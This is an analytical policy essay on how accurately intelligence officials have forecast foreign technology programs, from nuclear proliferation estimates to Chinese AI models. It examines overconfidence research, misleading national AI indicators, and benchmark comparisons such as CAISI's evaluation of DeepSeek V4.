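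Across all the numerical answers, the average score was 0.280, and 68 percent of participants did worse than 0.25. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something about the subjects, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of participants would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

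Participants were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Some chose from a list of phrases that American intelligence agencies recommend, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time.

Friedman also had a random group of participants spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it. That is encouraging for such brief training, but the trained group still did worse than people who always said 50 percent. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

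### A bias toward saying yes

The officials were more likely to believe false statements than to reject true ones. To check that the wording of the questions had not caused this, Friedman reversed it for some participants. For example, he asked half the participants how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 percent for 244 of them.

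Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with whatever they are asked to consider. Either tendency could inflate estimates of a rival's AI. An agency that asks its analysts only whether a Chinese company will have the world's best model in 2028 will probably get an estimate that is too high. It could instead ask them to divide 100 percent probability among all the companies that might have the best model, including American ones.

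These were quick survey answers, and officials presumably think harder about real decisions. The 58 percent figure may also reflect the choice of questions, since people are usually more overconfident about hard questions than easy ones. So the figure shouldn't be used to correct a formal intelligence estimate. It is more relevant to an official's first reaction to news of a foreign breakthrough, which can influence the official's later conclusions.

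### Why Canadian analysts did better

Intelligence analysts did far better in a study of their work. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts' probabilities were on the correct side of 50 percent for 94 percent of the forecasts, and their average Brier score was 0.074.

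The analysts' score of 0.074 has three parts. Someone who always forecast the overall rate at which the predicted events happened would have scored 0.240. The analysts lowered this by 0.182 because they could tell which events were more likely, but calibration error added 0.016. Most of that error came from underconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90 percent, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

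Differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. The Canadians were specialists forecasting events in the regions they covered, usually no more than a year ahead. Managers reviewed their forecasts, and the analysts often consulted other experts. They also had to defend their work to sceptical readers, which probably made them cautious. They were most underconfident about the difficult and important questions. Friedman's officials worked alone, answered questions about many subjects quickly, and faced no consequences for mistakes.

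The Canadian analysts could also choose what to predict, and no adjustment can account for questions they never tried to answer. Mandel and Barnes left out two groups of forecasts, those worded too vaguely to be given a number and those with unclear outcomes. These exclusions don't explain the good result, because the score rose to no more than 0.097 when they added either group back and treated the uncertain cases cautiously.

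Even intelligence professionals can forecast poorly. Friedman cites Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner's study of 99 American intelligence forecasts, which were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall.

A cabinet member reacting to a surprising Chinese model is in much the same position as Friedman's officials. A team that has followed Chinese AI companies for years is more like the Canadian analysts. But the Canadians were mostly forecasting politics, so their success doesn't show that such a team could predict a new technology.

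### How well did the United States judge nuclear programs?

Forecasts of which countries would build nuclear weapons are the closest precedent with a long record. Like AI, nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, and assessors had to judge intentions as well as capabilities.

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that close to 80 percent were correct. Accuracy rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent in 1960, according to the paper's online appendix. Of the judgments that analysts presented as certain, 6 of 14 were correct in 1957 and 1958, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 to 1966.

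Most of the early mistakes were false alarms. At least twice in the 1950s, analysts wrongly thought that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany each intended to acquire nuclear weapons. In the 1960s they judged all seven much more accurately.

Miller attributes the improvement to learning from these failures. An internal review of the 1958 estimate criticized American diplomats for reporting too little about the political reasons a country might want the bomb, and the State Department then asked its missions for more. Miller also cites a 1960 CIA study of the 1958 estimate's validity. Accuracy improved most for the countries that the agencies had made intelligence targets in 1958. For those countries, the Brier score fell from 0.520, far worse than always saying 50 percent, to 0.065.

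Other explanations fit the timing less well. The first American spy satellites began operating in 1959, but they concentrated on countries such as China and India, not on the allies that analysts were judging more accurately. President Kennedy gave nuclear proliferation more attention, but he took office in 1961, after accuracy had risen. Vaguer language doesn't explain the improvement either, since the share of assessments too vague to test was slightly higher in the 1950s.

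The analysts learned mostly by reviewing how they had reached their judgments and by collecting the information they had lacked. They could not have learned mainly from final outcomes, because their estimates usually looked ten years ahead. In 1960, for example, nobody could fully score a forecast from 1957.

### Why studies of the same record disagree

Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about the accuracy of nuclear intelligence. In a chapter of *The Politics and Science of Prevision*, edited by Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty (2020), Jonas Schneider reviewed 12 declassified American estimates of worldwide proliferation from 1957 to 1991. Eight greatly overestimated how many countries would seek or acquire nuclear weapons, three slightly underestimated it, and one had no overall error in either direction. Schneider thinks analysts relied too heavily on what a government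 could build when they lacked good evidence of what it wanted.

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount also found that overestimates were the norm when they compared estimates country by country in a 2014 article. *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper on the same question, covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It attributed the frequent overestimates mainly to policy, and partly to culture and organizations.

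Alexander Bollfrass reported in Good Authority, a political science website, that American and British assessments during the Cold War were correct well over 90 percent of the time. When agencies erred after 1960, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted.

| Study | What it counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| **Miller** | Individual judgments of countries' nuclear intentions, 1957–66 | About 80% correct, with many early false alarms |
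| **Schneider** | 12 worldwide estimates, 1957–91, each judged as a whole | 8 were much too high |
| ***Misunderestimation*** | Estimates of 16 countries that had tried to develop nuclear weapons | Overestimates were most common |
| **Bollfrass** | Assessments of past and current nuclear activity as well as forecasts | Over 90% correct for the United States and Britain, with mostly underestimates among the errors |

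Suppose analysts assess 20 countries and predict that three will build a bomb within ten years, but only one of the three does. They judged 18 of the 20 countries correctly, so Miller's method would score them as 90 percent accurate. Schneider's method would classify the same forecast as a large overestimate, because they predicted three new nuclear powers and only one appeared.

Miller scored a 1974 estimate of nuclear proliferation as 89 percent correct, but Schneider treats that period as a return to overprediction and points out that the analysts wrongly expected Taiwan to build a bomb by the mid-1980s.

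Analysts can also overestimate how many countries want nuclear weapons while underestimating the progress of those that do. This could explain some of the disagreement between Schneider and Bollfrass, but not why *Misunderestimation* found mostly overestimates even for countries that had tried to build weapons.

Small choices in scoring can determine whether a forecast counts as accurate. In 1969, British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) points out that India's first nuclear test came five years and four months later. The forecast was correct as written, but it would have misled a British minister about what was coming.

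### What the nuclear record suggests about AI

Bollfrass found that agencies were least accurate about large, complex nuclear programs, and that collecting more information about them didn't seem to make up for this. Agencies were also more likely to misjudge programs that produced civilian nuclear energy. The Soviet Union's program was very large, and it tested its first bomb in 1949, earlier than any of the American predictions recounted in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never happen.

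China's AI work is large, complex and mostly civilian, like the nuclear programs that were hardest to judge. International inspectors visited many civilian nuclear sites, and Bollfrass found that stricter inspections tended to improve intelligence assessments. Analysts judging AI programs lack this help because nobody inspects AI companies' computing centers in this way.

Bollfrass compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina and found that analysts usually described current capabilities correctly but had much more trouble with intentions. More information about intentions did not reliably help. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American analysts gave better than even odds that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years. They thought it could have about a dozen by 1970, but India had no such arsenal until about 20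 years later. Argentina probably never wanted a bomb, but its resistance to inspections made American analysts suspicious.

The expectation that India would copy China shows how a belief in arms races can produce false alarms. An analyst who thinks AI is a race may similarly assume that every American advance will push Beijing toward a crash program.

There is some evidence that expertise helps with long-range forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. The researchers caution that the samples were small and that participants had little time to think. They also chose subjects that, unlike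 AI, change slowly.

Tetlock and colleagues also note that people tend to underestimate how quickly a small yearly risk adds up, which matters for any long-range estimate. If a Chinese company has a 10 percent chance each year of taking the lead in AI, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

### Forecasts of AI progress

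Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI in the public tournaments whose results are now known. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict what share of a set of difficult mathematics problems AI would solve. They expected AI to solve about 13 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by 2025. It solved about 50 percent by June 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with AI experts and superforecasters. One question was when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. On that question alone, the Brier score was about 0.95 for the superforecasters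 and 0.84 for the AI experts.

The tournament included four questions about AI tests, and progress was faster than most participants expected on all of them. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7 percent chance and AI experts 24.6 percent. The same advances in language models helped with all four tests, so this is weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be.

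Both groups were overconfident: Friedman's officials believed the statements they were shown too readily, and the tournament forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The superforecasters' habit of expecting little change usually works well in world politics, but it made their forecasts less accurate when AI was improving so fast.

People who expect rapid AI progress can also overestimate it. Progress in 2025, for example, was slower than in the AI 2027 scenario.

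Analysts who misjudge how fast AI is advancing in general can misjudge when a rival will reach a given level, even if they are right about how far behind it is. Suppose that in 2022 an analyst accepted the AI experts' typical estimate that AI would reach gold level at the Olympiad in 2030, and correctly judged that a Chinese company would do so less than a year after an American one. The analyst would have expected a Chinese model at that level around 2030 or 2031. DeepSeek released one in November 2025, four months after the American announcements, so the forecast would have been wrong by about five years.

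### Past claims about China's lag

The tournament questions described here were about what AI would be able to do, not which country would do it. Very few forecasts of a foreign AI program have been scored, and there is no public collection comparable to Miller's nuclear assessments or the Canadian forecasts. The available record is mostly public remarks, few of which include a probability or define what "ahead" means.

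| Date | Claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2017** | Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, said China would catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025 | American companies had the strongest models in both years |
| **October 2021** | Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's software chief, told the Financial Times the AI contest with China was already over | The strongest publicly available models were still American in late 2026 |
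| **April 2024** | Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said Chinese companies were possibly two years behind | DeepSeek's R1 came close to a leading American model nine months later |
| **May 2024** | Schmidt said the United States was probably two or three years ahead | R1 appeared eight months later |
| **By September 2024** | Before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI told officials it was four to six months ahead of competitors | R1 appeared about four months after that model's release |

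Schmidt overestimated China in 2017 and underestimated it in 2024, so his mistakes don't reflect a constant bias for or against Chinese companies. Tsai exaggerated China's lag even though he headed a major Chinese company. OpenAI got the timing about right.

The research group Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and by 14 months at most. This is strong evidence against the 2024 claims if they were about the best models, though they could be defended as claims about chips or the whole industry.

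These five claims can't show whether experts generally overestimate or underestimate China, because they are the ones people remember, and surprising or mistaken predictions are more memorable than dull, accurate ones. Tsai's and Schmidt's 2024 claims also failed because of the same model, so they are almost a single mistake. A fair test would require collecting every dated claim from a group of experts before knowing which ones had proved right.

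Even a fairly small test of this kind could detect overconfidence as severe as Friedman found. An expert whose 90 percent predictions really came true 90 percent of the time would get six or fewer of ten independent predictions right only about once in 80 tries. Detecting a smaller error, such as predictions that come true 80 percent of the time instead of 90, would take many more predictions.

### Can AI forecasters learn fast enough?

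Nuclear analysts had time to learn because the technology changed slowly. A bomb needed enriched uranium or plutonium in 1966, as it had in 1957, so analysts who had misjudged Sweden could apply what they learned to the next estimate.

AI methods can change before forecasters find out whether they were right. In 2023, an analyst might reasonably have judged Chinese companies mainly by how much computing power they could use to train a large model. When a two-year forecast came due in 2025, companies were also improving models, including DeepSeek's R1, by training them to reason step by step and giving them more time to work on each answer. The analyst could have learned from the forecast's errors, but correcting it for 2023's methods would not have been enough to predict the next advance.

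An analyst who discovers that only 60 percent of the predictions they made with 90 percent confidence came true should be less certain about the next technology too. Officials in Friedman's survey showed similar biases when judging present facts and future events, which suggests that analysts could get quick feedback by practicing on questions that can be checked right away. An agency could ask its analysts how likely a newly released Chinese model is to pass a particular test, then run the test the same afternoon. This would improve their calibration, but it would not teach them which methods will matter in three years.

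American intelligence agencies have been slow to adopt even well-tested forecasting methods. For *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals about prediction markets and polls, which combine many people's forecasts and often beat traditional analysis. The agencies had not systematically used these methods in their reports. The interviews suggested that the reasons were bureaucratic politics, a lack of knowledge about how well the methods work, and decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities.

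## Which measures of national AI strength mislead?

To forecast a rival's progress, analysts usually start with things they can count, such as patents, chips or test scores. These proxy indicators stand in for a strength that nobody can measure directly.

People often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing, a habit the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called attribute substitution in 2002. One of their examples was a survey that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. A 2005 review found that question order usually matters much less than that. Still, an official who has just read that China holds most of the world's AI patents may judge China's strength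 in AI by that number.

### Papers, patents and people

Many widely cited numbers come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of publications, patents, talent and computing capacity. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that China produced 23.2 percent of the world's AI publications and 69.7 percent of its AI patents. The 2025 edition of the index gave the same percentages for 2023, so they may describe China's position before DeepSeek released R1.

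Paper counts tend to overstate China's position at the frontier, because the American companies with the strongest models publish little about how they built them. The quality of Chinese papers is a smaller concern, since China leads in citations as well as paper counts, and Caixin Global (2026) puts its share of the top papers at 41 percent.

The counts also change when researchers change subjects. In 2024 the United States led China by 788 to 322 in accepted papers on responsible AI, a field that includes bias and alignment. A year later China was ahead. CIW News' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* attributes the change to a shift in research focus.

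Of the common indicators, patent totals probably overstate China's strength the most. A patent shows that someone sought legal protection for an invention, whether or not anybody uses it. For years Chinese local governments paid companies to file patents, while many American developers kept their methods secret. CIW News reports that American patents get more citations from later patents than Chinese ones do.

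The number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent. This figure counts only arrivals, so it can give the false impression that the American AI workforce has collapsed. If 1,000 specialists used to arrive each year and 110 do now, the workforce still grows as long as fewer than 110 leave each year.

Counting AI researchers by where they trained can also make China look stronger than it is. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47 percent of leading AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States. But 42 percent worked in the United States and only 28 percent in China. China may have kept more of its graduates since then.

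### Money and computing power

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. The Chinese figure must leave out a lot, because Alibaba alone plans to spend almost $18 billion a year over three years. Private investment totals mostly count money that companies raise from outside investors, and leave out much of what established companies spend from their own profits and what governments provide. Brookings reports that Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, roughly 4.5 times Alibaba's planned yearly average. That compares only two companies, but it suggests the ratio of 23 exaggerates the American advantage.

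Announced plans have the opposite fault, since companies may carry them out late or not at all. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and DeepSeek intends to use them to answer users' queries, not to train models. An analyst who added these chips to China's current training capacity would count them too early and for the wrong use.

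Even the number of finished data centers is a poor guide to a country's AI strength. The United States has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk. In that total, a small facility for office records counts as much as the largest AI site in the world.

Counting a data center's buildings can overstate its capacity for AI. Cottier and Bye (2026) avoided this error in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, their Epoch AI study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Satellite images show nearly identical three-story buildings in three zones. A count would include the buildings in the northern zone, but these have few or no cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, which need far more cooling than ordinary servers.

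Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could shed, and so how much power its computers could draw. They estimated a total of 286 megawatts for four finished buildings in the other zones. Water vapor above the towers and colored blurs that indicate turning fans suggested that three of the four were operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts those three at 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the racks, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

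To compare the site with American ones, they converted these chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. A 910C performs at about 0.76 of an H100, so 105,000 of them are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and the older chips bring the total to about 81,000. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. But Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity. Even at the top of that interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

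Counting a country's AI chips in H100-equivalents can overstate or understate the computing power available to it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this unit compares chips by their peak number of operations per second. Epoch AI points out that slow memory and unreliable software hold Chinese chips back in practice, so the conversion probably makes them look more useful than they are. But a count of chips in China misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

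Trends in single components can mislead too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Someone who tracked only the memory would greatly overestimate how fast Huawei is catching up.

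### Does invention matter less than adoption?

Counts of papers, patents and frontier models mostly measure invention. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country's ability to spread new technology through its economy matters more for long-run power. His 2023 article *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* compares two historical cases. In the late nineteenth century, the United States trailed Europe in scientific breakthroughs but adopted new machinery widely. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union made impressive discoveries but was slow to use them outside a few favored industries. An observer who looked only at invention would have underrated the United States and overrated the Soviet Union. Ding thinks that people who focus on China's research output overrate China in the same way.

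Ding's historical cases are about technologies that took decades to spread and could not improve themselves. If AI speeds up AI research as much as some forecasters expect, the inventor could gain a large advantage before adoption has much effect. His argument is stronger for economic growth over decades than for a contest that a few years of research might decide.

Adoption is also hard to measure. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, but many factory robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI. Downloads are a weak measure too, because one user can download a model many times while thousands of others use it through a website. They do show that the most capable model is not always the most popular. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November 2025. In its first month, it was downloaded from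 the main sharing site only a tenth as often as R1 was in its first month, and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's open-weight model.

Owning the hardware also does not guarantee that people will use a country's models. Bresnick (2026) warns in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that Chinese models can spread using American chips and cloud services.

Comparing only the best chatbots leaves out most of the American and Chinese AI industries. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) describes a RAND study in which only about a fifth of the AI developers in each country built general-purpose models. American developers were more concentrated in software, health care and cybersecurity, and Chinese ones in robotics, vehicles and manufacturing. This suggests that chatbot rankings could lead Americans to underestimate Chinese AI in manufacturing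 and transport, though a count of companies doesn't show how well their products work.

### How test scores can hide a gap

Test scores come closest to measuring what a model can do, but they are easy to misread. The AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. It was comparing Arena scores (Fortune, 2026), which are ratings from a website where people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

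Arena ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between them means little. If the leading model has 1,500 points, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing that preference. Many voters also ask ordinary questions that any good model can answer, which hides how far the weaker model trails on harder tasks.

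### The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a comparison depends on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight model on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. These are five of the results.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SMT 2025** (mathematics contest) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
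| **GPQA-Diamond** (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| **CTF-Archive-Diamond** (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| **ARC-AGI-2 semi-private** (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| **PortBench** (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

To combine the results, CAISI adapted item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who take exams of varying difficulty. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

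*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50 percent chance of solving it. Raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. CAISI fitted θ and δ to the record of which models had solved which tasks, then rescaled capability so that every 200 points triple the odds.

V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12.5 times V4's (3^(460/200)). GPT-5.5 should therefore solve a task 93 percent of the time if V4 solves it half the time, and about 99 percent of the time if V4 solves it 90 percent of the time. As a result, the two models look much more alike on easy tests.

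CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old, and concluded that V4 lagged the frontier by that much. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Yet DeepSeek estimated in its technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

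Unpublished tests account for part of the difference. When test questions are public, a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or because they were in text collected from the internet, and the model can then score well from memory. ARC-AGI-2 semi-private and PortBench use unpublished questions, and V4 did much worse than the American models on both, as one would expect if its published scores were inflated.

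V4 may also be worse at those kinds of work. It also did badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI does not list among its unpublished tests. A tester could distinguish between the explanations by writing new questions in the style of a published test and seeing whether V4's score dropped more than its competitors' did.

The eight-month lag is also an average across five subjects, which CAISI weighted equally, and it hides large differences between them. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests, so it did not lag that model in mathematics. Its lag in hacking was large, although CAISI tested V4 on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest of that score.

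CAISI is an interested party, since it belongs to a government that wants American AI to lead. To limit bias, it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on one benchmark to check that it was running V4 properly. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But it could still have chosen tests that suit American models, and outsiders can't check the unpublished questions. The eight-month figure is still believable because it is close to Epoch AI's seven-month average, while a lag of only two months is much less plausible.

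### Kimi K3

The same problem arose in July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 with results on 35 benchmarks it chose itself. According to a count by the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry.

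A week after the announcement, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

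These results are preliminary. K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The testers also turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would not get the same results.

K3 can do harm even though it is far behind. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A government that cared only about who was ahead could miss that a freely available model had become able to attack small, poorly defended networks by itself.

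### What does a lag in months mean?

Estimates of the gap published in 2026 ranged from a few weeks to almost a year, partly because they measured different things.

| Source | Estimated Chinese lag | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| The Next Web, April | 2.7 percent | Arena ratings, from users' votes |
| DeepSeek, April | 3–6 months | The company's own judgment of V4 |
| CAISI, May | About 2 months | V4 on benchmarks DeepSeek chose |
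| CAISI, May | About 8 months | V4 on CAISI's benchmarks |
| Chow, July | Weeks | An impression after new Chinese releases |
| scaling01, July | About 1.5 months | K3 on an index weighted toward agents and short coding tasks |
| scaling01, July | 4.4–5.3 months | K3 on Epoch AI's index of general capability |
| scaling01, July | About 9–11 months | Forecast of how long China would take to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
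| Parekh and Ahmed, November | 9 months, or up to 9 | Expected effect of new American restrictions |

Most of these figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. scaling01 also estimated how long Chinese companies would need to match the best American model. The two figures differ if the countries progress at different speeds. An official trying to judge how long a lead will last needs the second figure, but it is a forecast and therefore less certain.

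Public comparisons of national AI strength usually leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Comparisons made public in those weeks understated the American lead, unless Chinese companies also had unreleased models that were just as good.

A constant lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. If the American frontier advances twice as fast as before, a Chinese model that is still eight months behind will trail by what used to be 16 months of progress.

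Quoting the lag in months also suggests that both countries are on one track toward the same goal. V4 was level with a strong American model in mathematics but well behind it in hacking, so it had no single position on such a track. Many Chinese companies are working on robots and vehicles, which the chatbot tests barely cover. "Eight months behind" may also lead readers to ask what happens when the leader reaches the goal, even though the test only compared scores. An agency could instead report a separate lag for each ability that matters to a decision, and no lag where the two countries are trying to do different things.

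### Rankings go out of date, but models can be tested

AI indicators lose their meaning unusually fast. K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Tests also lose much of their power to distinguish the best models from the merely good. Every model CAISI compared scored at least 90 percent on the three mathematics contests it used.

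However, AI analysts can examine a rival's published models directly, which analysts of foreign weapons could rarely do. In the early 1970s, Western experts judged the Soviet MiG-25 fighter largely from photographs and its speed, and many feared that it was highly maneuverable. In 1976 a defecting pilot flew one to Japan, where engineers took it apart and found a heavy steel aircraft built to fly fast in a straight line. By contrast, DeepSeek had published V4, so CAISI could run the model itself on rented chips.

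Such a test sets only a minimum for what the model can do, since someone with better tools or more patience may get more out of it. It doesn't show how many chips the developer owns or what its next model will be like. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best models, which would force American analysts to rely much more on patents, buildings and announcements.

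## Do intelligence agencies know enough about AI to judge foreign programs?

CAISI's test of V4 depended on staff who knew how to run the model. Judging the rest of a rival AI program, including its chips and plans, requires intelligence officers who understand AI. The public record shows that American testers can judge a published Chinese model well. There is much less public evidence that intelligence agencies can judge the program behind it, though their best work may be secret.

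### What the work requires

The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who hunted for Germany's atomic scientists in the Second World War, remarked that a Mata Hari with a physics doctorate is hard to find even in detective stories (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, *Book Review Roundtable*). Intelligence agencies have a similar problem hiring people to assess AI. They need people who can follow Chinese technical papers, reproduce a developer's results and estimate the computing power behind a model, and who also qualify for a security clearance.

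DeepSeek's technical report on V3 is a good example of what a trained reader can check. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, or small piece of text, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. The total is

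6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 10^10 chip-seconds. To complete about 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip must have averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 per second. An H800 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and twice that at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. The chips therefore ran at between a sixth and a third of their top speed, which is believable for a large training run. A rate above the maximum would have meant that DeepSeek used more chip-hours than it reported.

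Anyone can confirm the parameter count from the published model but has to take DeepSeek's word for the number of training tokens. Even so, an official who can't estimate the chip-hours from these two numbers can judge DeepSeek's figure only by deciding whether to trust the company.

### Who judges foreign AI for Washington

In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), President Biden acknowledged that much of the expertise in AI was "concentrated in the private sector" and told agencies to address a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government." He divided the testing of AI models among several agencies. CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, would lead unclassified tests, the National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department would handle nuclear risks.

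Biden also ordered a review of intelligence priorities to help agencies identify foreign threats to the American AI industry. The review mainly concerned theft and sabotage, which an agency could identify well without knowing how good foreign models were. A classified annex covered adversaries' use of AI, so he may have given other orders in secret. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump more directly told agencies to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

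The results are mostly classified. According to Defense One (2026), the intelligence agencies' public threat assessment for 2026 gave AI far more attention than the previous two and called China "the most capable competitor." That phrase includes no date, probability or measure of the gap, so nobody could check its accuracy later.

Some of the offices best placed to make longer-range forecasts have shrunk. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), Senator Michael Bennet asked Clayton, Trump's nominee for Director of National Intelligence, about "depleted staffing levels" at the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates. The previous director, Tulsi Gabbard, had abolished the council's Strategic Futures Group, whose subjects included technology. Clayton replied that he did not yet know the details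 and would review the council. Bennet gave no staff numbers, so it is unclear how much capacity the council has lost.

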